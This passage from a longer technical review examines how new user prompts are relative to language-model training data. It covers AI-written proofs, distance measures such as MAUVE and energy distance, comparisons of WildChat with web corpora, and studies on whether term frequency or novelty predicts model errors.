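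In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP conjecture. The theorem compares two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the first row and c and d in the second, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. There are efficient ways to calculate the determinant of a large table using addition and multiplication, but the theorem shows that there are none for the permanent.

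Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the two lower bounds on the number of operations for an n-by-n table:

$$e^{\Omega\left((\log n)^{4/3}\right)} \ \text{(Anthropic)}, \qquad e^{\Omega\left((\log n)^{5/4}\right)} \ \text{(OpenAI)}$$

The symbol Ω means "at least a constant multiple of". A polynomial such as n³ equals e raised to the power 3 log n. Both exponents eventually outgrow any fixed multiple of log n, so no polynomial number of operations is enough.

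The VP≠VNP problem had been open since the late 1970s, so neither model could have learned a published proof. 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* that the proofs came out about four hours apart and share some ideas but differ at key steps. Tom Gur, a researcher at Cambridge, thought the advance went far beyond mathematicians' existing techniques. If he is right, at least some of the method was new, as well as the result.

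Other proofs combined known techniques in a new way. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* is by a researcher who proved a weaker form of a theorem in 2016 and left the stronger form open. The AI proof built on the 2016 paper and got further by using tricks that specialists in other areas of mathematics probably already knew. Similarly, OpenAI says it disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart using ideas mainly from algebraic number theory, a distant field. In these cases the corpus probably contained most of the techniques but not their combination.

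The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to optimization problems, seems to have needed more invention. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz says that the proof introduces a "completely new bizarre code", in contrast to the codes researchers had used before. This is her first impression of a difficult paper, but she had worked on the conjecture for years and is well placed to recognize a borrowed technique.

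These proofs show that models can solve problems whose solutions were not in their training data, but they are weaker evidence of how new the requests were. The statement of a famous conjecture appears in many papers, and proving theorems is a common exercise in post-training, so a phrase search or an embedding comparison would probably rate the request as familiar. The proofs are also selected successes, and without a count of failed attempts they don't show how often models succeed.

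Novelty also can't fully explain which attempts succeed. The mathematician who proved the 2016 theorem had given the stronger version to GPT-5.5 about a month before the AI proof appeared, and it made little progress. Neither GPT-5.5 nor the system that found the proof had a published solution to learn from.

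## Comparing whole collections of prompts and training text

A phrase search or an embedding distance scores one input at a time. Researchers can also compare a whole collection of prompts with a whole corpus, and the two approaches can give different results. Suppose one web document in 100,000 is a limerick, but one prompt in ten asks for one. Every limerick request may have close precedents in the corpus, yet the share of prompts that ask for limericks is 10,000 times the share of documents that are limericks.

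Ackerman, Kour and Farchi (2023), in *Characterizing how 'distributional' NLP corpora distance metrics are*, explain why averaging the scores of single inputs can miss this. One of their examples is the average Hausdorff distance, which averages each text's distance to its nearest neighbor in the other collection. Another is the energy distance, which compares typical distances between the collections with typical distances inside each one. If X and X′ are random texts from one collection, and Y and Y′ are random texts from the other, it is

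$$2\,\mathbb{E}[d(X,Y)] - \mathbb{E}[d(X,X')] - \mathbb{E}[d(Y,Y')]$$

Suppose stories make up 3 percent of a corpus and 30 percent of prompts. For simplicity, let the distance be 0 between two stories or two non-stories, and 1 between a story and a non-story. Every prompt then has a text in the corpus at distance 0, so the average nearest-neighbor distance is 0. The energy distance is 2 × (0.30 − 0.03)², or about 0.15, because it also depends on how common stories are in each collection.

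Measures of the overall mix have the opposite weakness, since they could miss a small group of very unusual prompts. In a simulation, Ackerman and colleagues gradually moved a cluster containing 10 percent of one collection's points away from the rest. A nearest-neighbor measure rose steadily from the start, while a measure that uses only each collection's average and spread hardly changed at first.

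### What people ask for and what the web contains

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) compared WildChat with the websites C4 was drawn from. Annotators labeled the 2,000 websites that contribute the most tokens to C4 by the kind of service each provides. The researchers then sorted 100 WildChat conversations by hand to develop categories they could relate to those services, and had GPT-4o label 1,000 more. The table shows the largest contrasts.

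| Category | WildChat conversations | Web data |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | over 30% | no figure, but "poorly represented" |
| News | under 1% | nearly 40% of tokens from the largest websites |
| Sexual role-play | 12% | under 1% of the largest websites have sensitive content |

The news figure is high partly because the study looked at the largest websites. C4 draws on almost 16 million sites, and Longpre and colleagues estimate that news makes up only 11.5 percent of all its tokens. Websites of organizations and individuals account for nearly half. News is still much more common in C4 than in WildChat, but the difference is smaller than it is for the largest sites.

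The evidence on creative writing is weaker, because the list of website types had no category for it. Annotators chose among types such as shops, news sites, social media and blogs, or wrote their own description. A site full of amateur fiction could count as social media, and a large forum received one label covering both its short stories and its technical advice. The study shows that people often ask for creative writing, but it doesn't measure how much C4 contains.

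One of the two figures on sexual content is a share of conversations, while the other is a share of websites classed as "sensitive", which include those with drug content, violence or hate speech. The sexual category in GPT-4o's instructions also covered illicit requests, so some of the 12 percent may not be sexual. The figure is still close to the 10 percent that Gupta and colleagues found in WildChat's English conversations. Part of the contrast comes from filtering, which removed much of the sexual material from C4's crawl.

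GPT-4o could give a conversation several labels, and it made errors on 18 percent of the 50 prompts the researchers checked. Errors matter most for rare categories. A news share of under 1 percent means fewer than ten conversations out of 1,000, so a few wrong labels could change it considerably.

Longpre and colleagues list several caveats. WildChat's users found the chatbot on a technical website, and some may have been testing it for inappropriate behavior. The conversations cover one product over about a year, and the categories are coarse. News articles might help a model answer questions that GPT-4o labeled as general information. Sampling conversations rather than users also gives extra weight to the few heavy users who wrote most of the requests for fiction, so the typical user's requests may differ much less from the web than the overall traffic does.

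### Labels for pages instead of websites

Labeling individual pages avoids some of these problems, because stories and technical advice from the same forum can receive different labels. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned 200-billion-token sample of Common Crawl into 24 topics and, separately, 24 formats, such as tutorials, question-and-answer forums and academic writing. They used a large Llama model to label example pages, then trained small classifiers on those labels to sort the rest.

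*BeyondWeb* (2025) used these format labels to estimate how much web text resembles a chat. Transcripts, customer support pages, FAQ pages and question-and-answer forums made up 3.67 percent of RedPajama. Separately, GPT-4o classified fewer than 2.7 percent of 10,000 random RedPajama documents as conversational. By either definition, back-and-forth exchanges are a small part of the web, but they make up almost all of what a chatbot receives.

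Developers can change the mix of text that a model trains on. *BeyondWeb* describes small models whose training data was 10, 20 or 50 percent conversational web text. Their benchmark scores improved modestly, with diminishing returns. *FineInstructions* (2026) turns real user queries into templates and uses them to convert pretraining documents into instructions and answers. A web crawl may therefore not represent a current model's training mix well.

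The supply of web text is also changing. Longpre and colleagues found that by April 2024, news sites supplying nearly 45 percent of the news tokens from the largest websites had asked at least one AI-related crawler to stay away entirely, up from 3 percent a year earlier. If developers comply, later corpora will contain a smaller share of news, which would make them more like WildChat in that respect but leave them with less information about recent events.

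### Small shares of very large corpora

A category that is rare in a corpus can still have a very large number of examples. If 2.7 percent of a six-trillion-token corpus were conversational, that would be 162 billion tokens, as much text as 2.3 billion prompts of the average length in LMSYS-Chat-1M. Even a category that made up one token in 100,000 would have 60 million tokens, or more than 800,000 such prompts. So the findings about creative writing and role-play are not evidence that these requests lack precedents.

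A large share does not guarantee a precedent either. C4 contains plenty of news, but none of it can report on an election held after the crawl. Comparing shares shows which kinds of text the model processed often relative to how often they appear in prompts, but checking whether a particular prompt has a match still requires a search.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the section on perplexity used for whole texts, makes the difference between rare and absent explicit. For categories with shares qₖ among prompts and pₖ in the corpus, it is

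$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P) = \sum_k q_k \log_2 \frac{q_k}{p_k}$$

In the example where stories make up 30 percent of the prompts and 3 percent of the corpus, the divergence is 0.67 bits. It grows slowly as the corpus share of stories shrinks, and becomes infinite only if the corpus has no stories. This makes the formula awkward for real samples, where a rare category can easily be missing by chance.

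### MAUVE and other measures of distance

Choosing categories by hand limits what a comparison can find. *MAUVE* (Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) introduced a measure that derives its categories from the data. It was designed to compare model-written and human-written text, but it works on any two collections.

The program first turns every text into an embedding, using a language model's internal state. It then groups the embeddings from both collections into clusters, about one for every ten texts, and calculates what share of each collection falls into each cluster. This produces two lists of shares, P and Q. To avoid infinite divergences, it compares each list with mixtures of the two:

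$$R_\lambda = \lambda P + (1-\lambda) Q, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1$$

A mixture has some weight in every cluster that either collection uses. For each λ, the program plots a point with the coordinates

$$\left(e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \| R_\lambda)},\; e^{-c\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \| R_\lambda)}\right)$$

where the divergences use natural logarithms and c is a constant that the researcher chooses. The MAUVE score is the area under the resulting curve. If the two lists are identical, every divergence is 0 and the area is 1. Lower scores mean that the collections differ more.

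With c set to 5 and two clusters, the story example scores roughly 0.8, even though both collections contain both kinds of text. Two collections with no cluster in common would score 0.004, or 0.5 if c were 1, so a MAUVE score means little without its settings. The developers therefore recommend using it only for relative comparisons with identical settings. They also recommend several thousand texts from each collection, because smaller samples make the collections look more similar than they are.

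In *Measuring the Measuring Tools*, Kour, Ackerman and colleagues (2022) tested MAUVE and seven other measures on collections made by mixing two sets of short user messages, such as banking questions and requests to a general assistant, in gradually changing proportions. A good measure should give a larger distance between mixtures whose proportions are further apart. MAUVE and a simple comparison of word counts ranked the distances most reliably, and MAUVE's scores were closest to linear in the proportions. This supports using MAUVE on user prompts, although banking questions are fairly easy to tell apart from other subjects.

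A MAUVE score doesn't show how two collections differ. When Wettig and colleagues clustered embeddings of web pages, the clusters matched the pages' topics much better than their formats (an overlap of 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for format, on a scale from 0 to 1). If the embeddings behind a MAUVE score behave similarly, prompts about a new subject would lower the score more than a new kind of request about an old subject.

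### How much prompts differ from one another

*Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) presents the LENS framework, the largest application of MAUVE to user prompts. LENS measures how much one set of WildChat prompts differs from another, and whether a model fine-tuned on the first set does worse on the second. It uses the opening prompts and replies from 479,000 conversations classified as English.

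Seegmiller and Preum divided the prompts by time, user and place. They sorted the prompts by date into 12 equal parts, which they call months. They put users into eight groups according to when they first appeared in the log and how many prompts they sent per day. The places were nine locations, including California, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Pairing training sets with test sets from a later month, another user group or another place produced 192 settings.

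Seegmiller and Preum fine-tuned three base models on each of 27 training sets, producing 81 fine-tuned models. The base models were Llama 3 with eight billion parameters and two Qwen2.5 models with seven and 14 billion. In each setting, they compared the fine-tuned model with an "oracle", a copy of the same base model fine-tuned on prompts from the test set's own period, user group or place. Both models answered 100 test prompts, and GPT-4o chose the better answer or declared a tie.

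Besides MAUVE, LENS uses three measures of difference. The Δ-score is the chance that a random test prompt is more typical of the training prompts than a random training prompt is, so 0.5 means no difference and lower values mean a larger difference. BLEU measures how many short n-grams the collections share. Perplexity comes from the model after fine-tuning on the training prompts. The table gives averages over the three base models, with the loss and win rates of the model trained on other prompts.

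| Comparison | MAUVE | Δ-score | BLEU | Perplexity (rescaled) | Losses | Wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.0086 | not reported | not reported |
| Later months | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.0100 | 44% | 37% |
| Other user groups | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.49 | 0.0075 | 87% | 2% |
| Other places | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.0186 | 88% | 1% |

(Ordinary perplexity cannot be below 1, so Seegmiller and Preum must have rescaled theirs.)

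The random splits give the MAUVE score expected when two samples differ only by chance. The splits by time, user and place all score far below that, so prompts evidently vary with each. Each sample had only 1,000 prompts, fewer than MAUVE's developers recommend, but the random splits were the same size, so the comparison is reasonably fair.

Perplexity barely changed across months and was slightly lower for other user groups than for random splits. It roughly doubled for other places, but the results varied widely. Seegmiller and Preum suggest that pretraining on vast amounts of text lowers the models' perplexity on unfamiliar prompts. Perplexity could also stay the same if later prompts had newer subjects but more regular wording.

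Seegmiller and Preum read 90 pairs of prompts to see what had changed, choosing training prompts that were typical of the training set and test prompts that were not. Later prompts tended to be longer and to specify the format of the answer. For example, one early prompt asks for sentences with the word "impartial", while a later one gives long instructions for writing Midjourney prompts. Seegmiller and Preum describe this reading as exploratory, and they deliberately selected prompts that exaggerate the contrast.

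### What the loss rates can support

Seegmiller and Preum report an average loss rate of 73 percent and conclude that moderate shifts in prompts are associated with large drops in performance. However, the loss rate measures how often GPT-4o preferred the oracle's answer, not by how much, so a model could lose most comparisons because its answers were slightly less detailed.

MAUVE scores also don't track losses across different kinds of division. The models lost twice as often on prompts from other user groups as on prompts from later months, even though the other groups' prompts were closer to the training prompts. Prompts from California and Tokyo had a MAUVE score of 0.54, the same as the average across months, yet the model trained on Tokyo prompts lost 77 percent of its comparisons on Californian ones. Within each kind of division, larger shifts tended to go with more losses. For example,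 both increased as the gap between the training and test months grew.

One reason for the mismatch is that the time comparisons were designed differently. In the user and place comparisons, the two models trained on entirely separate groups. In the time comparisons, the oracle for a given month trained on a sample from all months up to and including that one, so in the last month only about a twelfth of its examples came from the test period. The other model trained on a sample from the earlier months. Both samples therefore came largely from the same months, which would make a close result likely even if prompts had changed a great deal.

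Near-duplicates probably also helped the oracles. Seegmiller and Preum removed exact copies but not prompts made from the same template. One template, which asks for a very short reply to a message, appeared several times in the small sample they read of prompts from high-volume users. An oracle for that group would have trained on many near-copies of its test prompts, along with an OpenAI model's replies.

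The results for place may reflect language and individual habits as much as geography. One of the prompts from Paris is in French, although the data are supposed to be English, and Seegmiller and Preum suggest that dialects and second-language English contribute to the difference. If the data include many such prompts, they would lower MAUVE and give the Paris oracle an advantage that has little to do with what people in Paris ask for.

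The published examples also suggest that a few heavy users may have written many of the prompts from some places. Both prompts chosen as typical of Pennsylvania ask for scripts about college sports teams. Two from Massachusetts ask for "vividly detailed" stories, one set in a zombie television series and the other in ancient Rome. Each place contributed only 5,000 training prompts, and some WildChat users revised one story dozens of times. Keeping all of a person's prompts on one side of each split would not solve this, because most of the prompts from that place would still be that person's. A better test would limit the number of prompts per user.

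Even so, a result of 88 percent to 1 percent is surprisingly lopsided for two copies of one base model after a single pass over 5,000 or 10,000 examples. A difference in general quality can't explain it, because the design includes every pair of groups in both directions, and a model that was simply better should have won many of its comparisons on other groups' prompts. The paper reports no win rates for two models trained on different random samples, a control that would have shown whether something in the procedure favored the oracle. Without that control, the loss rates for users and places are weak evidence of how much a change in prompts harms a model.

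The experiment is also smaller than its headline totals suggest. The total of 4.68 million training prompts includes each training set once for every setting and base model that used it. The 27 sets contain about 225,000 prompts altogether, some of which may appear in more than one set.

### From other prompts to pretraining text

LENS compares prompts with earlier prompts used for fine-tuning, not with the pretraining text of Qwen or Llama. How much two groups' requests differ from each other does not determine how common those requests are on the web. The MAUVE score of 0.05 between Paris and Pennsylvania therefore does not show whether the requests from either place are common or rare there.

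Differences among prompts limit how far a measurement of novelty applies. If 60 percent of the n-grams in Californian prompts were missing from Dolma, the figure for prompts from Moscow or from the following year could be quite different. Estimates from one part of WildChat therefore need checking on other parts before being applied to the whole log, let alone to other services.

MAUVE could compare WildChat directly with a pretraining corpus, but the score would probably be close to its minimum because the two differ in format. Most prompts are short and address an assistant, while most corpus documents are whole web pages, so even prompts on very common subjects might fall into separate clusters. Comparing prompts with the opening questions of forum threads, matched for length and language, would be more useful. Two random samples of forum questions could serve as the baseline, as the random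 splits do in LENS.

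## Whether novelty scores predict model errors

A novelty score can accurately measure an input's distance from the corpus and still predict the model's errors poorly. Models can solve ten-digit sums that almost certainly appear nowhere in the corpus, yet fail on familiar-looking questions such as "Who won last night?"

Testing whether a novelty score predicts errors requires answers that someone can mark right or wrong. Few user prompts have such answers, so nearly all the evidence comes from benchmark questions. LENS used real prompts but compared them with other prompts instead of a pretraining corpus.

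### Early evidence from term frequencies

Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, gave simple arithmetic to three open models and counted how often each number occurs in the Pile, the models' pretraining corpus. They then compared accuracy on the most and least frequent terms:

$$\Delta = \text{accuracy}(\text{top 10\% by frequency}) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom 10\%})$$

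With two worked examples in the prompt, the six-billion-parameter model GPT-J solved 35.9 percent of the multiplication problems, and the gap was 77.6 percentage points. It solved 88.2 percent of the additions, with a gap of 16.8 points. With eight examples, it converted decades into years, which only requires adding a zero, with 99.6 percent accuracy, and the gap disappeared.

Even the rare numbers in this study occur millions of times in the Pile, so the gap concerns frequency more than novelty. Difficulty may also explain part of the gap, because the multiplied numbers were all below 100, and small or round numbers such as 2 and 10 are both common in text and easy to multiply. Difficulty can't explain all of it, since accuracy was more than 20 points higher for 24 than for 23, but Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim.

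Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the pretraining documents relevant to factual questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", these were the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25 percent of the TriviaQA questions that had about ten relevant documents in its corpus, and more than 55 percent of those that had about 10,000.

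Two experiments tested whether question difficulty explains why models do worse on questions with fewer relevant pretraining documents. In the first, people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, unlike the models, but they had the background text in front of them, so their scores reflect reading more than recall. The second, stronger test compared a 4.8-billion-parameter model trained on C4 with another trained on C4 without the relevant documents for a sample of questions. Accuracy fell most on the questions that had lost many documents. Both models answered the same questions, so difficulty cannot explain the drop.

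### Tests on newer models

*Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) tests whether the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 responds differently to the same fact when the order of the names is reversed. One set of questions was about whether one person was married to another. In each pair, one name occurred at least 100,000 times in Dolma and the other at most 1,000 times. The model confirmed 70.9 percent of the marriages when the more common name came first and 45.0 percent when the rarer name did. For siblings, the difference was 11.1 points, and it shrank to 0.7 when the rarer name occurred 10,000 to 100,000 times. When both names were common, order made no significant difference.

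A score that counts each name separately would be the same for both versions of a question, so it could not predict this 26-point difference, but a score that depends on word order, such as perplexity, might. But the reported comparison used only true statements, so part of the difference may arise because models answer yes more often when a famous name comes first.

*Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests how models compare two entities when the more frequently mentioned one is the wrong answer. For example, a model that picks the more frequently mentioned country will wrongly say that France is larger than Brazil. The researchers followed four OLMo 2 models through pretraining and used a regression to estimate whether each model's choices depended most on frequency, the order of the names or the true values.

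At the earliest available checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter model, frequency was the best predictor in 15 of 18 versions of the task. On the question of country size, that model began to rely on the true values after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about a trillion. The models with one and seven billion parameters never did, and came to favor a position in the prompt instead. A frequency score can therefore predict a model's errors early in training but lose much of that power later.

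Chan and colleagues also trained small models on corpora in which every country occurred about equally often. These models relied less on frequency early in training and learned the task sooner. This supports a causal effect of frequency, although selecting documents to even out the countries also changes the subjects the corpus covers.

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection*, Zhang, Gotti and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of a novelty score as an error detector. They searched 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama for the n-grams in benchmark questions and tested 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter models trained on that corpus. The table shows the percentage of question n-grams missing from the corpus.

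| Questions | 3-grams | 4-grams | 5-grams |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 3.3 | 15.0 | 32.0 |
| NQ-Open (factual questions) | 4.8 | 21.1 | 44.4 |
| CoQA (questions about a supplied passage) | 1.6 | 9.4 | 24.8 |

On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the frequency of the question's wording predicted whether the model answered correctly with an AUC of only about 0.6. On CoQA, which supplies a passage containing the answer, it had no measurable relationship with accuracy. The CoQA result matters for deployment because users often attach the document that contains the answer. The probability the model assigned to its own answer was a better predictor on all three benchmarks.

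Combining that probability with corpus frequencies in a simple decision tree raised the accuracy of error detection from 77.3 to 78.1 percent on TriviaQA and from 71.2 to 72.8 percent on CoQA. The gain on NQ-Open was larger, from 58.8 to 72.7 percent, but the reported accuracies are consistent with test sets of only about 33 questions. The tree also isolated a group of wrong outputs, some of which were the label for a new question instead of an answer. Part of the gain therefore came from detecting a formatting failure from the frequency of the output rather than of the question.

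None of these experiments establishes how well frequency predicts errors in the leading commercial models, whose corpora are secret. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tested 32 open and proprietary models on 1,094 questions about rare knowledge, using a public corpus as a proxy, and cautions that its findings about exposure are only associations. Kandpal and colleagues' results give some support for such proxies, because their document counts ranked TriviaQA questions similarly in five corpora, with correlations from 0.87 to 0.97.

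### Perplexity and the separation of true from false

In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether unfamiliar wording affects how a model represents facts internally. They used ten models from the OLMo, Llama and Gemma families and statements from four datasets, including MMLU and TruthfulQA. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation, unusual word order and translation into French and Spanish, then measured how well true and false statements could still be told apart.

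Two of their methods train a small classifier, called a probe, on the model's internal states. The third prompts the model to judge whether the statement is correct and compares the probabilities of the two possible replies. Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on each altered dataset, so a decline should reflect a change in the model's internal states and not just a probe's failure to adapt to new wording.

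On simple statements, all three methods had an AUC of at least 0.96 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The AUC fell as the alterations raised average perplexity. This decline occurred in every model family, with slopes ranging from −0.07 for a small Gemma model to −1.53 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

To check that perplexity reflected the training data, Haller and colleagues compared it with the average frequency of each statement's 6-grams in Dolma. The correlation was −0.69, so more frequent wording went with lower perplexity. Because the check used averages for about a dozen versions of one dataset, it supports using perplexity to compare groups of altered statements but is weak evidence for using perplexity on single prompts. When they replaced perplexity with the 6-gram counts, the separation of true from false statements still weakened as the wording became rarer.

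Some results do not fit a simple link between novelty and model errors. Translation barely changed perplexity but reduced the AUC more than the other alterations did. Subjects with lower perplexity were not consistently more robust either, since US history declined sharply while electrical engineering remained robust. Typos are an imperfect way to create novelty because they can remove information. A misspelled name may be harder to identify even for a reader who has seen that misspelling before.

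Weaker separation is also different from a wrong answer. On MMLU, separation declined at about the same rate for questions the model had originally answered correctly as for the full set. The study is good evidence that changes in wording disturb a model's internal representation of facts, but it does not measure how many more errors users would see.

### Similarity across whole benchmarks

Yauney, Reif and Mimno (2023), in *Data Similarity is Not Enough to Explain Language Model Performance*, found little evidence of a general link between similarity and accuracy on the multiple-choice part of BIG-bench Lite, a varied set of difficult tasks. They tested Pythia-6.9B, which was trained on the Pile, and two models pretrained on C4. One of these, Flan-T5 XL, was also instruction-tuned on more than 1,800 tasks.

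The table gives rank correlations between each measure and the models' scores on the tasks, without worked examples. The second column shows the sign each correlation would have if similar tasks were easier.

| Measure | Expected sign | Pythia | T5 | Flan-T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence between two-word frequencies | − | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.67 |
| MAUVE | + | −0.36 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| Similarity to the nearest document | + | 0.08 | −0.10 | 0.14 |
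| Average similarity to the nearest 1,000 documents | + | 0.07 | −0.05 | 0.19 |
| Perplexity of the question | − | 0.09 | −0.13 | −0.16 |
| Perplexity of the correct answer | − | 0.44 | 0.09 | −0.21 |

None of the correlations was significant after Yauney and colleagues corrected for the number of tests. But the reported significance levels imply only about 16 tasks, so a correlation had to exceed roughly 0.7 in magnitude to be significant. The experiment could easily have missed a moderate relationship. The correlation of −0.67 for Flan-T5, the best-performing model, is in the expected direction and may be worth testing again with more tasks.

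Comparing individual questions avoids some of this problem. Yauney and colleagues searched the entire corpus for the document closest to each sampled question. Within a task, the questions that Pythia answered correctly were not significantly closer to the Pile than those it got wrong. The researchers also found no link on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks.

There was also no sign that MAUVE and nearest-document similarity measured the same thing. Both should rise as a task becomes more similar to the corpus, but their correlation was −0.48 for C4 and −0.38 for the Pile. Neither correlation was significant.

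Multilingual data gave a different result. One task was to decide whether a forum post was about bicycles or theoretical computer science. Pythia did best on the English posts, whose token frequencies were closest to those of the Pile, and its accuracy generally fell as the researchers translated more of each post. The pattern was similar on a second task, which was to identify how two sentences were logically related.

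Later work has shown that similar documents can help a model answer particular questions, though it has not overturned the finding that similarity is a poor predictor across ordinary benchmarks. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) selected questions that OLMo 2 had just learned to answer early in pretraining. They replaced the most relevant documents from the preceding stretch of training with unrelated ones and retrained the model over that stretch. The table shows percent accuracy on these questions when they chose the documents to replace by shared words or by embeddings.

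| Model and benchmark | Original documents | Without word matches | Without embedding matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 |
| 1B, SciQ (science) | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| 7B, SciQ (science) | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 |

Accuracy fell in every case but stayed well above the roughly 25 percent expected from always choosing the most common answer. The model had only just learned these questions, so accuracy would probably fall less for knowledge it had acquired from many earlier documents.

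### Why the results conflict

Differences in difficulty can either create a link between novelty and errors or hide one. Suppose a prompt's error rate rises by a points for each standard deviation of novelty and by b points for each standard deviation of difficulty. If novelty and difficulty have a correlation of ρ, a study that measures only novelty will find a slope of

$$a + b\rho$$

With a = 5 and b = 20, a correlation of 0.25 doubles the apparent effect of novelty to 10 points, while a correlation of −0.25 reduces it to zero. The arithmetic study may exaggerate the effect of novelty, since rare numbers also tend to be harder to multiply. Kandpal and colleagues suggest that questions about rare subjects tend to be simpler, so results on factual questions may understate the effect.

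Yauney and colleagues show that a task can become harder with little change in how similar its text is to the pretraining data. They kept the same forum posts but changed the question to whether the author had posted before or after noon. The text was nearly as close to the Pile as before, but accuracy fell to chance.

A narrow range of similarity could also hide a real effect. If novelty and errors have a correlation r across all possible inputs, and a benchmark covers only a fraction u of the usual spread in novelty, the expected correlation within that benchmark is

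$$r' = \frac{ru}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2u^2}}$$

This assumes a straight-line relationship with constant scatter. With r = 0.6 and u = 1/3, r′ is only 0.24, far too small for a study of 16 tasks to detect. Yauney and colleagues acknowledge that all their English benchmarks may be close to the corpora. Translation created much larger differences, and Kandpal and colleagues' document counts ranged over several powers of ten, which may explain the clearer effects in both cases. Benchmark averages can also hide failures on rare material, a problem that *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) identifies in existing evaluations.

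Another explanation is that many scores measure topic similarity, while accuracy depends on the task or the answer. In Kandpal and colleagues' study, the number of documents matched on the question's subject alone no longer predicted accuracy when fewer than five documents also mentioned the answer. A novelty score for a live prompt has the same limitation because the correct answer is usually unknown. In the study of semantic duplicates, finetuning on text that merely resembled benchmark problems likewise had little effect.

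Model size explains some of the conflict, but its effect varies. Yauney and colleagues tested no models larger than about seven billion parameters, and results from models that perform near chance provide little evidence about what makes questions easier. In Chan and colleagues' experiment, larger models learned to compare true values instead of frequencies. Yet the 32-billion-parameter model in He and colleagues' study still depended strongly on the order of rare and common names. A larger model may stop making frequency-related errors on an easy task but still make them on a harder one.

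### An experiment to separate novelty from difficulty

A better test would change how novel a prompt is without changing the prompt. Researchers could adapt Nadkarni and colleagues' method, starting with a few thousand prompts that have checkable answers, including real ones from conversation logs. They would randomly split the prompts into two sets and search an open corpus for close precedents of each prompt. They would then train two models the same way, except that model A's training data would leave out the precedents for set 1 and model B's would leave out those for set 2.

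Both models would then answer both sets. The average effect of removing precedents is

$$E = \frac{1}{2}\Big[\big(\text{Acc}_B(1)-\text{Acc}_A(1)\big)+\big(\text{Acc}_A(2)-\text{Acc}_B(2)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose model B scores 70 percent on set 1 and model A scores 58, while on set 2 model A scores 66 and model B scores 56. The effect is the average of the 12-point and 10-point gaps, or 11 points. Both models answer the same prompts, so prompt difficulty cancels out, and averaging the two gaps cancels any general difference in quality between the models.

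The researchers could also calculate each novelty score against both versions of the corpus. For each prompt, a change in score would reflect only the missing precedents. If larger changes in score accompany larger drops in accuracy, the score measures a kind of novelty that affects the model. If a score predicts which prompts are hard but its changes do not track the drops in accuracy, it probably measures difficulty. Leaving in one, ten or 100 precedents for different prompts would show how quickly the effect diminishes as precedents are added.

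The replacement documents should match the originals in source, length and general subject, because otherwise removing precedents would also change the mix of topics. Each condition would need several training runs, because Nadkarni and colleagues got different results when they repeated exactly the same stretch of training. The search would miss some precedents, so the measured effect of novelty would be too small.
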